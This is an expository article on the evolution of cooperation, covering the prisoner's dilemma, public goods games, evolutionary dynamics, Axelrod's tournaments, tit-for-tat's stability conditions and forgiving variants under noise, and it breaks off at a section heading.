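# Tit-for-tat, altruistic punishment and the evolution of cooperation among artificial agents

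## Prisoner's dilemmas, public goods and repeated play

Game theorists, biologists and social scientists study how cooperation evolves among agents that would gain by cheating one another. The agents may be bacteria, people or computer programs. Much of the research concerns two explanations. The first is that agents that expect to meet again can repay help with help and harm with harm, as in tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. The second is that some agents accept a loss to punish cheats, even when the punishment brings them no material return. Most models of both explanations assume that players have the same options and the same power to hurt each other. It is harder to determine whether the explanations still hold when one player is far stronger than the other, and that question makes sense only once the equal case is clear.

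### The dilemma in a single round

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two arrested robbers, each of whom can go free by confessing against the other.

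The payoffs are T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
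|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is therefore the dominant move, meaning it is better whatever the partner does, and two players who both reason this way get 1 each when both could have had 3 by cooperating. A player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way and never compares them with the other player's, so the argument also holds when the stakes are unequal.

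Theorists usually add the condition that 2R exceeds T + S. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so two players who meet repeatedly do better by cooperating every time than by taking turns exploiting each other.

The donation game is a simpler version of the prisoner's dilemma. As *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) defines it, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, while a defector incurs no cost and gives nothing. Mutual cooperation earns each player b − c, mutual defection earns each 0, a lone cooperator gets −c and a lone defector gets b. In an example from the mathematician Karl Sigmund's *Punish or perish*, each player can pay $1 to give the other $3, so each gains $2 if both give.

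The two versions differ in what a player gains by defecting. In the donation game a defector saves exactly c whatever the partner does, so R + P = T + S. With T, R, P and S equal to 5, 3, 1 and 0, R + P is 4 and T + S is 5. Defecting then gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against another defector, and no choice of b and c reproduces that. The donation game is convenient because a player's total over many rounds depends only on how often each side cooperated, not on when. Researchers can also state many of the theory's conditions in terms of the single ratio c/b.

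### Repeated play and the last round

Now suppose that after every round the same two players meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is then 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w), which is two when w = 0.5 and ten when w = 0.9. When w = 0.9, steady mutual cooperation earns each player 30 points on average, and steady mutual defection earns 10. This 20-point difference is much larger than the 2 points a player gains by cheating a cooperator once.

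But they look small only to a player whose partner will respond to what the player does. If the partner will always cooperate or always defect regardless, the player has no reason to cooperate. Repetition helps by allowing conditional strategies, in which a player chooses how to treat a partner based on what the partner has done. It makes little mathematical difference whether w is the chance of another round or a discount that an impatient player applies to future payoffs. John Nash had already pointed this out in his comments on a draft of Flood's report.

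Cooperation depends a good deal on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they know the game has exactly ten rounds, then in round ten there are no later rounds to affect, so they face an ordinary one-shot dilemma and both defect. In round nine they know that nothing they do will change round ten, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, shows that permanent defection is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that are best replies to each other at every point the game could reach.

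People mostly do not play this way. In long games of known length they behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Nash's explanation was that nobody can reason backwards through a hundred moves. Other critics dispute the argument's premises. After eight rounds of mutual cooperation, each player must still be certain that the other will defect in the ninth because the other is rational, even though by that standard the other has acted irrationally eight times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks there is some probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. However, the relaxed assumptions also allow many equilibria with very little cooperation.

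Backward induction appears to rule out cooperation even in real relationships. It works whenever the players share knowledge of some upper limit on the number of rounds, even one far beyond the likely end, and real relationships always have such a limit. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot serve a customer more than 10¹² times, so the argument implies that the two should cheat each other today. The repeated game with a constant w avoids this conclusion only formally, by always leaving some chance of a further round. A stronger objection is that hardly anyone could start the induction, because both parties would need to work out the exact point at which the future stops being worth protecting, and each would need to be sure that the other had reached the same answer. Sigmund notes that experimenters take the simpler precaution of not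 telling their subjects when a repeated game will finish.

### More than two players

Many of the cases that people care about, such as taxes, fisheries or clean air, involve a group. The public goods game is the usual model. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter supply the version in use here (Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*). Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whoever contributed it. A player who contributes g tokens, in a group that contributes G in total, therefore ends the round with

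20 − g + 0.4G.

A contributed token returns 0.4 to its giver, a loss of 0.6, but returns 1.6 to the group as a whole. In general, with *n* players and a return of *a* to each player per token, there is a dilemma when *a* is less than 1 and *na* is more than 1.

Suppose three players contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes none. The project then holds 60 tokens, and each player receives 24 from it. The three contributors finish with 24 each, while the free rider finishes with 44 because it also kept its own 20. If the fourth player had contributed everything too, all four would have finished with 32.

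| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

However many others contribute, a contributor who stops gains 12 tokens, and each other player loses 8. With only two players, this becomes a donation game in which giving a token costs the giver 1 − *a* and gives the partner *a*. Larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute. If the project still multiplies contributions by 1.6 but divides the total among sixteen people, each token returns only 0.1 to its contributor.

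Repeated play also lets players retaliate less precisely in a group than in a pair. A player can answer a free rider in kind only by no longer contributing, which takes 8 tokens from each of the other contributors as well as from the free rider. Sigmund asks whom one reciprocates with in a group that has one cooperator and one cheat. This problem explains the interest in costly punishment, which a player can aim at one person.

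### How strategies evolve

So far the players have reasoned about what to do. In the 1970s the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price took the reasoning out. In their evolutionary game theory each member of a population simply has a strategy, payoffs stand in for reproductive success, and strategies that earn more become more common. The basic equation, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, review along with its alternatives, is the replicator equation:

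rate of change of a strategy's share = share × (its payoff − the population's average payoff).

Suppose that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a share x of a large population cooperates and partners meet at random. A cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 4x + 1. The defector always earns x + 1 more, so the share of cooperators shrinks unless there are no defectors at all. Although selection always favours the higher earner, the population's average earnings fall from nearly 3, when almost everyone cooperates, towards 1, when almost everyone defects.

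An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can invade once everyone uses it. A strategy passes Maynard Smith's test for this if its users score more against one another than a mutant scores against them, or if those scores tie and a user scores more against the mutant than the mutant scores against its own kind. In the one-shot game, defection is stable because defectors get 1 from each other and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperation is not stable, because a lone defector among cooperators gets 5 while they get 3 from each other.

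In the repeated game, no strategy is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense if any other strategy can appear as a mutant. In a population where everybody reciprocates and so everybody cooperates, a mutant that cooperates unconditionally behaves like its neighbours and earns what they earn. It ties with them both against reciprocators and against other mutants, so it can spread by chance. For some years the literature contained both proofs that particular strategies were stable and proofs that none could be, until Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed that the proofs relied on different definitions. Under their weaker definition, a strategy is still stable if a mutant ties with it on both counts. Many strategies, perhaps too many, meet this definition. If w is high enough, stable strategies can support any degree of cooperation from none to complete. This kind of stability can explain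 why a cooperative population stays cooperative, but not why one would arise in the first place.

The replicator equation also describes an infinitely large population, where chance averages out. The usual model for finite populations is the Moran process. At each step, one individual, picked with probability proportional to its fitness, copies itself, and the copy replaces an individual picked at random, so the population size stays constant.

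Suppose nine cooperators and one defector each play the one-shot game with all the others, and fitness equals average payoff. The defector averages 5 and each cooperator 24/9, or about 2.7, so the cooperators' combined fitness is 24. The process therefore copies the defector with probability 5/29, about 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if copying were random. The number of defectors rises in the next step with probability 0.16 and falls with probability 0.08. The formula in Traulsen and Hauert gives the defector's descendants a 49 per cent chance of eventually taking over the population.

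The benchmark for such figures is 1/N, the chance that a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over a population of N, which here is 10 per cent. Selection favours a mutant's takeover if its chance is higher than that. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, uses this benchmark to define a stricter notion of stability: selection must work against a single mutant when it first appears, and the mutant's chance of replacing the residents must also be below 1/N. A strategy can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Where two strategies each do best among their own kind, the replicator equation sets a threshold share that the rarer one must exceed before it can grow, and a single newcomer in a large population falls short of it. Nowak and colleagues proved that selection still favours the newcomer's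 takeover whenever that threshold is below one third, provided that payoffs only slightly influence who gets copied and the population is large but finite.

*Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) derives the replicator equation from the Moran process as the population grows and selection weakens. Neither model depends on genes. The replicator equation follows whether organisms reproduce in proportion to their fitness or people imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) uses both the Moran process, which models births and deaths, and a rule for cultural change in which one individual compares its payoff with another's and may adopt the other's strategy. Computer programs can also be selected this way if someone keeps more copies of those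 that score well. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran tournaments between programs in the early 1980s, calculated how their numbers would change if each one's share of the next generation grew with its score.

The choice of copying rule still matters. Bendor and Swistak argue that people, unlike organisms, would switch only to the most successful strategies, so one that was only above average would not spread. Copying also cannot introduce a strategy that nobody has used, whereas a player who works out the best reply can. A single replicator equation of this kind applies only when every member of the population faces the same table of payoffs, which is not true of a strong agent and a weak one.

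## Tit-for-tat and the conditions under which it is stable

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move, so it requires a memory of only that move. Some similar strategies are easy to confuse with it. Unconditional cooperation cooperates every time. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Suspicious tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move but opens with a defection. The table gives the first six moves of each strategy, with unconditional defection for comparison (C is cooperate, D is defect).

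| Strategy | Its moves if the partner defects only in round 3 | Its moves against tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat's moves against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | C C C D C C | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| **Grim trigger** | C C C D D D | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| **Unconditional cooperation** | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | D C C D C C | D C D C D C | C D C D C D |
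| **Unconditional defection** | D D D D D D | D D D D D D | C D D D D D |

The first three strategies behave identically until a partner defects. Unconditional cooperation then keeps cooperating, grim trigger defects permanently, and tit-for-tat defects until the partner cooperates again. To restore cooperation with tit-for-tat, the partner therefore has to cooperate in a round in which tit-for-tat defects. Tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat start with opposite moves, so they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. A single mistaken move between two tit-for-tat players has the same effect, and theorists later designed more forgiving variants to deal with it.

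### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. For the first, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), he recruited mainly game theorists, who submitted 14 programs, and he added a fifteenth that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The highest total score won. Two programs that always cooperated would each get 600 points from their match, and two that always defected would each get 200.

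The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest of the entries. It averaged 504 points a match, just ahead of a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi with 500. The random program came last with 276. The eight programs that Axelrod classed as "nice", meaning never the first to defect, took the top eight places, and the eighth finished 71 points a match ahead of the ninth. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores (its first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol).

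Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent. It defects only if its partner defected in the previous round, so over a match it defects either as often as its partner or one time fewer. It therefore finishes either level or T − S = 5 points behind. Against a program by Johann Joss, for example, it lost by 230 to 225. Joss's program outscored 12 of its opponents, more than any other entry, but came twelfth on points. Tit-for-tat did better because many more of its matches settled into mutual cooperation, which gives both sides high scores.

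Tit-for-tat won again in the second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the results of the first before they designed their programs (Axelrod, 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). This time they did not know how long a match would last. The rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of ending the match, which makes w about 0.997 and the median match 200 rounds long, but Axelrod actually drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) infer in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that the lengths were 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds.

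Axelrod's 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation* describes the ecological simulation that followed the tournament. Programs multiplied according to their scores against the current mix, and no new strategies appeared. The weakest programs dwindled first. Paul Harrington's program, which had come eighth in the tournament by exploiting them, prospered for a while but died out once they were gone. Tit-for-tat held first place throughout, and after a thousand generations it was still growing faster than any other program.

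Axelrod attributed this success to four properties. Tit-for-tat is nice, which keeps it out of needless conflict. It is retaliatory, so a partner who tries defecting has little reason to continue. It is forgiving, which lets cooperation resume. It is also clear, so a partner can see that cooperating is the way to do well against it.

### How long the relationship must last

A tournament's result depends on which strategies enter. In 1981, Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton answered a separate question in *Science*, giving the exact conditions under which tit-for-tat can resist newcomers once everybody uses it.

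If a player's partners all use tit-for-tat, each partner's next move depends only on the player's last move. The player therefore always faces a partner who is about to either cooperate or defect. The possible future payoffs in each situation are the same however many rounds have passed, so the player loses nothing by making the same choice whenever that situation recurs. Since tit-for-tat opens by cooperating, only three courses of play need checking: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating between defection and cooperation.

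Always cooperating earns

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

Always defecting earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). This is no better than cooperating if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Alternating earns T, then S, then T again, for a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). This is no better than cooperating if

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit-for-tat is stable if w is at least as large as the larger of these two fractions. With the usual payoffs the first is 1/2 and the second is 2/3, so the game must last at least three rounds on average. If w is 0.6, two tit-for-tat players earn 7.5 each. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 6.5, but one who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 7.8 and can invade.

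Alternating works because tit-for-tat forgives so readily. After each defection, the alternator accepts the sucker's payoff for one round and can then exploit its partner again. Grim trigger never allows a second exploitation, so only the first condition applies to it, and it is stable whenever w is at least 1/2. Quick forgiveness therefore means that cooperation needs a longer relationship to be stable, even when nobody makes mistakes.

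In the donation game both fractions equal c/b. A player that defects once saves c now but, with probability w, loses a benefit of b in the next round, so it gains nothing on average if wb is at least c. In Sigmund's example, where giving $1 provides the partner with $3, w need only be 1/3. If c and b differ between the players, each has its own threshold.

### Stable defection and how a cluster breaks in

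Always defecting is also stable, for any value of w. In a population of unconditional defectors, a newcomer's cooperation never changes how its partners behave, so each cooperative move earns S instead of P. When w is 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 points from each match, while the defectors earn 10 from each other. The point it loses by cooperating in the opening round is enough to stop it from spreading.

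Axelrod and Hamilton's solution was that the newcomers might arrive in a cluster, for instance as a group of relatives or neighbours who interact with each other more than chance would dictate. Suppose that a share p of the newcomers' matches are with one another, and that they are so few that the defectors hardly ever meet them. When w is 0.9, a match between two tit-for-tat players earns each of them 30. The newcomers therefore average 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds the defectors' 10 once p is above 1/21, or slightly less than 5 per cent. The general condition is

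p > (1 − w)(P − S) / [R − wP − (1 − w)S].

The required share falls as relationships become longer, from about 14 per cent when w is 2/3 to about 0.5 per cent when w is 0.99.

Clustering does not help defectors in the same way. In a tit-for-tat population with w = 0.9, a defector earns 14 from each tit-for-tat player and 10 from each fellow defector, while tit-for-tat players earn 30 from each other. Defectors therefore average at most 14 however they cluster, so a small cluster fails just as a lone defector does. This makes it easier for a population to move from defection to tit-for-tat than to move back.

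Chance can also help tit-for-tat get started. If everyone meets at random and w is 0.9, tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors once they make up 1/17 of the population, or about 6 per cent. That is below the one-third threshold in the rule Nowak and colleagues proved, so selection favours even a single tit-for-tat player taking over in the populations the rule covers.

### Is tit-for-tat the best strategy?

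No strategy is best against every partner when w is high enough. The best reply to an unconditional defector is to defect from the start, and the best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate from the start, but a player has to make the first move before knowing which one it faces. When w is 0.9, opening with defection against grim trigger earns at most 14 instead of 30, while opening with cooperation against an unconditional defector earns at most 9 instead of 10. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, risking the smaller loss to avoid the larger one, which is the better choice unless nearly everyone defects.

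Even when tit-for-tat is stable, unconditional cooperators can drift into the population. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) adds that they may have an advantage over tit-for-tat players, because tracking a partner's moves takes effort. Defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators. When w is 0.9, a defector earns 50 from each of them and 14 from each tit-for-tat player, so it does better than the residents once unconditional cooperators make up more than 44 per cent of the population.

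Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to combinations of mutants. According to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, is evolutionarily stable when different kinds of mutant can appear. Suppose mutation keeps introducing a few suspicious tit-for-tat players into a tit-for-tat population. A strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row ignores their opening defection and earns 27 against them when w is 0.9, whereas tit-for-tat keeps alternating with them between cooperation and defection and earns 23.7. Both strategies earn the same against everyone else in the population, so the more tolerant one spreads.

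Defection is vulnerable to similar sequences of mutants. Suspicious tit-for-tat can drift into a population of defectors because it always defects against them. If it becomes common, a single tit-for-tat player can invade, earning 23.7 from each resident while the residents earn 10 from one another. García and van Veelen (2018) conclude in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be upset by some sequence of mutants. If the set of possible strategies is unlimited, populations keep moving between more and less cooperative equilibria.

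Tit-for-tat's tournament record also depends on how Axelrod set up the tournaments. Rapoport and colleagues reanalysed the first one by dividing its 15 programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and sending the winner of each group to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 per cent of these tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent, and a third program won 25 per cent.

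The reanalysis is good evidence that the format mattered, but weaker evidence that the other two programs were better in general. Both beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, the score that results if a program cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects in the last two. They could do this because the first tournament had a known length. Tit-for-tat tied for last place when Rapoport and colleagues matched only the eight nice programs against one another, but in the original scores it was only four points out of nearly 4,800 behind the winner.

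Rapoport and colleagues also question Axelrod's decision to rank programs by points, since most sports count wins. Tit-for-tat wins no matches, so it would come last if ranked by wins. But points are the better measure for evolution, because strategies spread according to the points they score, and a strategy scores more by drawing 600 to 600 than by winning 230 to 225.

Their point about payoffs is stronger. If T, R, P and S are 50, 1, −1 and −50, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but tit-for-tat is stable only if w is at least 49/51, which means the game must last more than 25 rounds on average. They also cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which the winning strategy depended on the payoffs.

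### Later tournaments

Knight and colleagues restored the original code of Axelrod's second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, which had originally come third, won 31 per cent. It plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating defections, and it starts defecting if its opponent appears to be random or mostly uncooperative. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so Borufsen's program might have won with different random numbers.

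Knight and colleagues then added up to four later strategies to the field, in every possible combination from a library of 209. Tit-for-tat won between 61 and 85 per cent of these tournaments, depending on how many newcomers there were. These wins are weak evidence of robustness, because four newcomers hardly change a field of 63 and many of the original entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with rules like tit-for-tat. When all 209 joined, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, which came sixteenth. Knight (2025), in a blog post about the work, calls it a mistake to generalise from Axelrod's second tournament. That is right about the rankings, but the stability condition does not depend on them.

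Machine learning produced the strategies that now lead such tournaments. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes a tournament of 176 strategies that was run 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top 11 places by median score, and tit-for-tat never won. The leader was a lookup table that chooses each move based on the partner's first two moves and both players' last two. The trained strategies had an advantage because their designers had trained them against many of the opponents they faced in the tournament.

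Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*) reduced that advantage by drawing the entrants for about 45,600 tournaments at random from 195 strategies. Trained strategies still did best in matches of fixed length without errors, but no strategy did well in every kind of tournament. In an earlier version of the study (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*), tit-for-tat's median position in the fixed-length tournaments without errors was about a third of the way down the field.

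In Glynatsi and Knight's tournaments where matches ended at random, unconditional defection had the second-best median rank. The stability condition largely explains this. For each tournament, they drew the chance of a match ending after each round uniformly between 0 and 1, so w was below 2/3 in about two thirds of these tournaments, too low for tit-for-tat to be stable. When the chance of ending was at most 0.1, unconditional defection dropped out of the top 15, and the strategies that ranked highly included trained strategies and grim trigger.

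### How Axelrod's four properties have fared

Niceness, meaning never defecting first, has held up best. The eight nice programs won 99.7 per cent of the regrouped tournaments that Rapoport and colleagues examined, and the top scorers in Harper and colleagues' tournament were also nice. But niceness succeeds only when matches are long enough, since unconditional defection does well in short ones.

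Later evidence also supports retaliation. Glynatsi and colleagues found that strategies that tended to cooperate after a partner had exploited them ranked lower in every type of tournament. This makes the case for forgiveness less clear. Tournament winners often cooperated about half the time after being exploited, but some never did. In Harper and colleagues' tournament, a strategy that defects permanently after its partner's second defection came fourteenth out of 176. Forgiveness helps much more when players make mistakes.

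Clarity has the least support, since the most successful strategies include neural networks and lookup tables that an opponent would struggle to understand. Some strategies gain from behaviour that only their own kind can interpret. In a 2004 tournament, Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and sacrifice their own scores to help a chosen few, and three of them took the top places. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, pitted 164 strategies against one another in pairs in the Moran process. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", a pattern of moves that identifies others of the same type. However, Axelrod argued that clarity helps because a partner who understands a strategy will learn to cooperate with it. Most tournament programs follow fixed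 rules and cannot learn in this way, so their results are weak evidence of how much clarity would help with a partner who can.

Axelrod also advised players not to be envious, meaning that they should not try to earn more than their partners. Glynatsi and colleagues instead recommend being "a little bit envious", because the winners of their tournaments often showed some tendency to exploit opponents. They suggest a possible explanation from earlier work by Harper and colleagues, whose trained strategies cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. This works in a tournament because the weak opponents remain for every match. In Axelrod's ecological simulation, Harrington's program prospered this way only until the strategies it exploited disappeared.

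## Mistakes, forgiveness and the more optimistic variants

The conditions for tit-for-tat's stability assume that players always make the move they intend and always see their partner's move correctly. But people and animals sometimes make the wrong move or misread their partner's. Theorists call both kinds of error noise, and tit-for-tat performs poorly under either.

### How one mistake spreads

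Suppose that two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating when A defects by mistake in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| **B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

In round 4, B copies A's defection from round 3, while A copies B's cooperation. In round 5, A copies B's retaliation. From then on they alternate as tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat do, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If A had cooperated in round 3 but B had misread the move as a defection, the same alternation would have started in round 4.

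Only another mistake can end the alternation, and it may make things worse. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, both have cooperated and the trouble is over. If the player who was about to cooperate defects, both have defected, and they keep defecting until a third mistake. When the two kinds of slip are equally likely, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. The long-run average is therefore

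(1/4 × 3) + (1/2 × 2.5) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.25.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, write this average payoff as (R + S + T + P)/4, which does not depend on the error rate. If mistakes are ten times rarer, the pair takes ten times as long to reach the same mixture of outcomes. Two players who choose every move by tossing a coin also average 2.25. If mistakes can only turn cooperation into defection, as when help fails to arrive, the pair does even worse, because nothing gets them out of mutual defection.

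### Four ways to recover

An optimistic variant of tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and sometimes cooperates after a defection without waiting for the partner to make amends. The simplest is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single mistake between two such players triggers no retaliation. But a partner who defects every other round also avoids retaliation and averages 4 points a round, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5, so tit-for-two-tats is not stable against this strategy, however long the relationship lasts. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, tit-for-two-tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it. It came twenty-fourth in the second, because other entrants had written programs that exploited strategies this forgiving.

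Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and forgives each defection with a fixed probability q by cooperating anyway. After a mistake, the pair has a probability q of returning to cooperation each round, so retaliation lasts two rounds on average when q is 1/3. A partner cannot predict which defections will go unpunished, but one who knows q can still work out whether defecting raises its average payoff.

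Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, keeps track of who was at fault. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts it in bad standing unless the defection is justified, meaning that the player was in good standing and its partner was not. A contrite player defects only when it is justified. If one of two contrite players defects by mistake, it loses its good standing and cooperates in the next round while its partner retaliates. Both are then in good standing, so the first player does not retaliate in turn and cooperation resumes. The strategy is only partly optimistic, because a contrite player accepts punishment it has earned but does not forgive an unprovoked defection until its partner has cooperated again.

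Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, chooses its next move based on its own last payoff, repeating its previous move after T or R and changing it after P or S. It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. If two players use this strategy and one defects by mistake, the exploited player switches to defection while the other, having just earned T, defects again. Both now get P, so both switch, and cooperation resumes. The strategy is optimistic after mutual defection, because it cooperates without waiting for the partner to cooperate first, but it retaliates immediately if the partner exploits it.

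The table compares the strategies in a very long game with the usual payoffs and rare mistakes. The second column shows how much two copies of a strategy lose in total after one defects by mistake.

| Strategy | Combined points lost to one mistake | Its average against an unconditional defector | The most a partner can average against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 per round until the next mistake | 1 | 3 |
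| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3)** | 3 on average | 0.67 | 3 |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from a mistake within two rounds but loses the most points in doing so, since one of those rounds is mutual defection. It also does worst against an unconditional defector, because it cooperates every second round and the defector exploits it each time.

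### How much generosity is safe

A generous player has to stop short of making defection profitable. One way to exploit it is to defect once and then go back to cooperating. In a very long game, this gains the partner T − R in the first round. In the next, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the partner R − S. Cheating in this way does not pay if

q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

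The partner could instead defect all the time, earning T whenever the generous player forgives and P otherwise. The average is qT + (1 − q)P, which is no more than R if

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The highest safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller of these two limits. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so generous tit-for-tat should forgive one defection in three. At q = 1/2, a partner who alternated between defecting and cooperating would average 3.25 per round, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. In the donation game, both limits equal 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when giving up $1 gives the partner $3.

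Selection also tends to push generosity towards this level. When the others forgive less than a third of defections, a player who forgives slightly more than they do earns more, because retaliation ends sooner. When they forgive more than a third, a player who forgives slightly less earns more, and at exactly a third, forgiving slightly more or less doesn't change what a player earns.

If the game may end after any round, the two conditions are those for tit-for-tat's stability with w replaced by w(1 − q). With the usual payoffs, w(1 − q) must be at least 2/3. A player can therefore forgive at most 26 per cent of defections when w is 0.9, and none when w is 2/3. Forgiving a defection has the same effect on a would-be cheat as a greater chance that the game will end before retaliation.

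### When win-stay, lose-shift is stable

After mutual cooperation or mutual defection, a partner who uses win-stay, lose-shift is about to cooperate. A player can cooperate for two rounds and earn 2R. Or it can defect, earn T, and then earn P in the round of mutual defection that follows, after which the partner is ready to cooperate again. In a very long game with rare errors, the strategy is therefore stable if

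2R > T + P.

In the donation game this becomes b > 2c. The usual payoffs lie on the boundary, since 2R and T + P are both 6. When the game may end, the condition is R + wR > T + wP, which the usual payoffs would satisfy only if w were greater than 1, so any chance of the game ending gives the defector a small advantage. If a player pays $1 to give the partner $3, win-stay, lose-shift is stable once w exceeds 1/2, compared with 1/3 for tit-for-tat.

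In return, win-stay, lose-shift is protected against unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by mistake, it earns 5 and keeps defecting until another mistake stops it. *The Social Life of Automata* (Sigmund, 1998) points out that unconditional cooperators therefore cannot spread among its users, as they can among tit-for-tat or contrite players, so defectors never find easy victims. Some people seem to play in a similar way. *The Pavlov Strategy*, a post on LessWrong, cites a 1996 experiment by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski in which 70 per cent of the subjects used strategies like it. Unlike players of the pure strategy, however, these subjects eventually stopped cooperating with unconditional defectors.

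The recovery also depends on both players moving at the same time. If they instead take turns, each responding to the other's latest move, two win-stay, lose-shift players react to one mistaken defection by repeating a cycle of two defections and one cooperative move until the next mistake. Two tit-for-tat players do even worse and keep defecting. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, found no strategy with a one-round memory that is both cooperative and evolutionarily stable in this version of the game once errors occur. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that selection could still lead to a cooperative mixture of strategies. The most common was Forgiver, which retaliates once after being exploited and then cooperates again whatever the partner does.

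### Which mistakes, and whose

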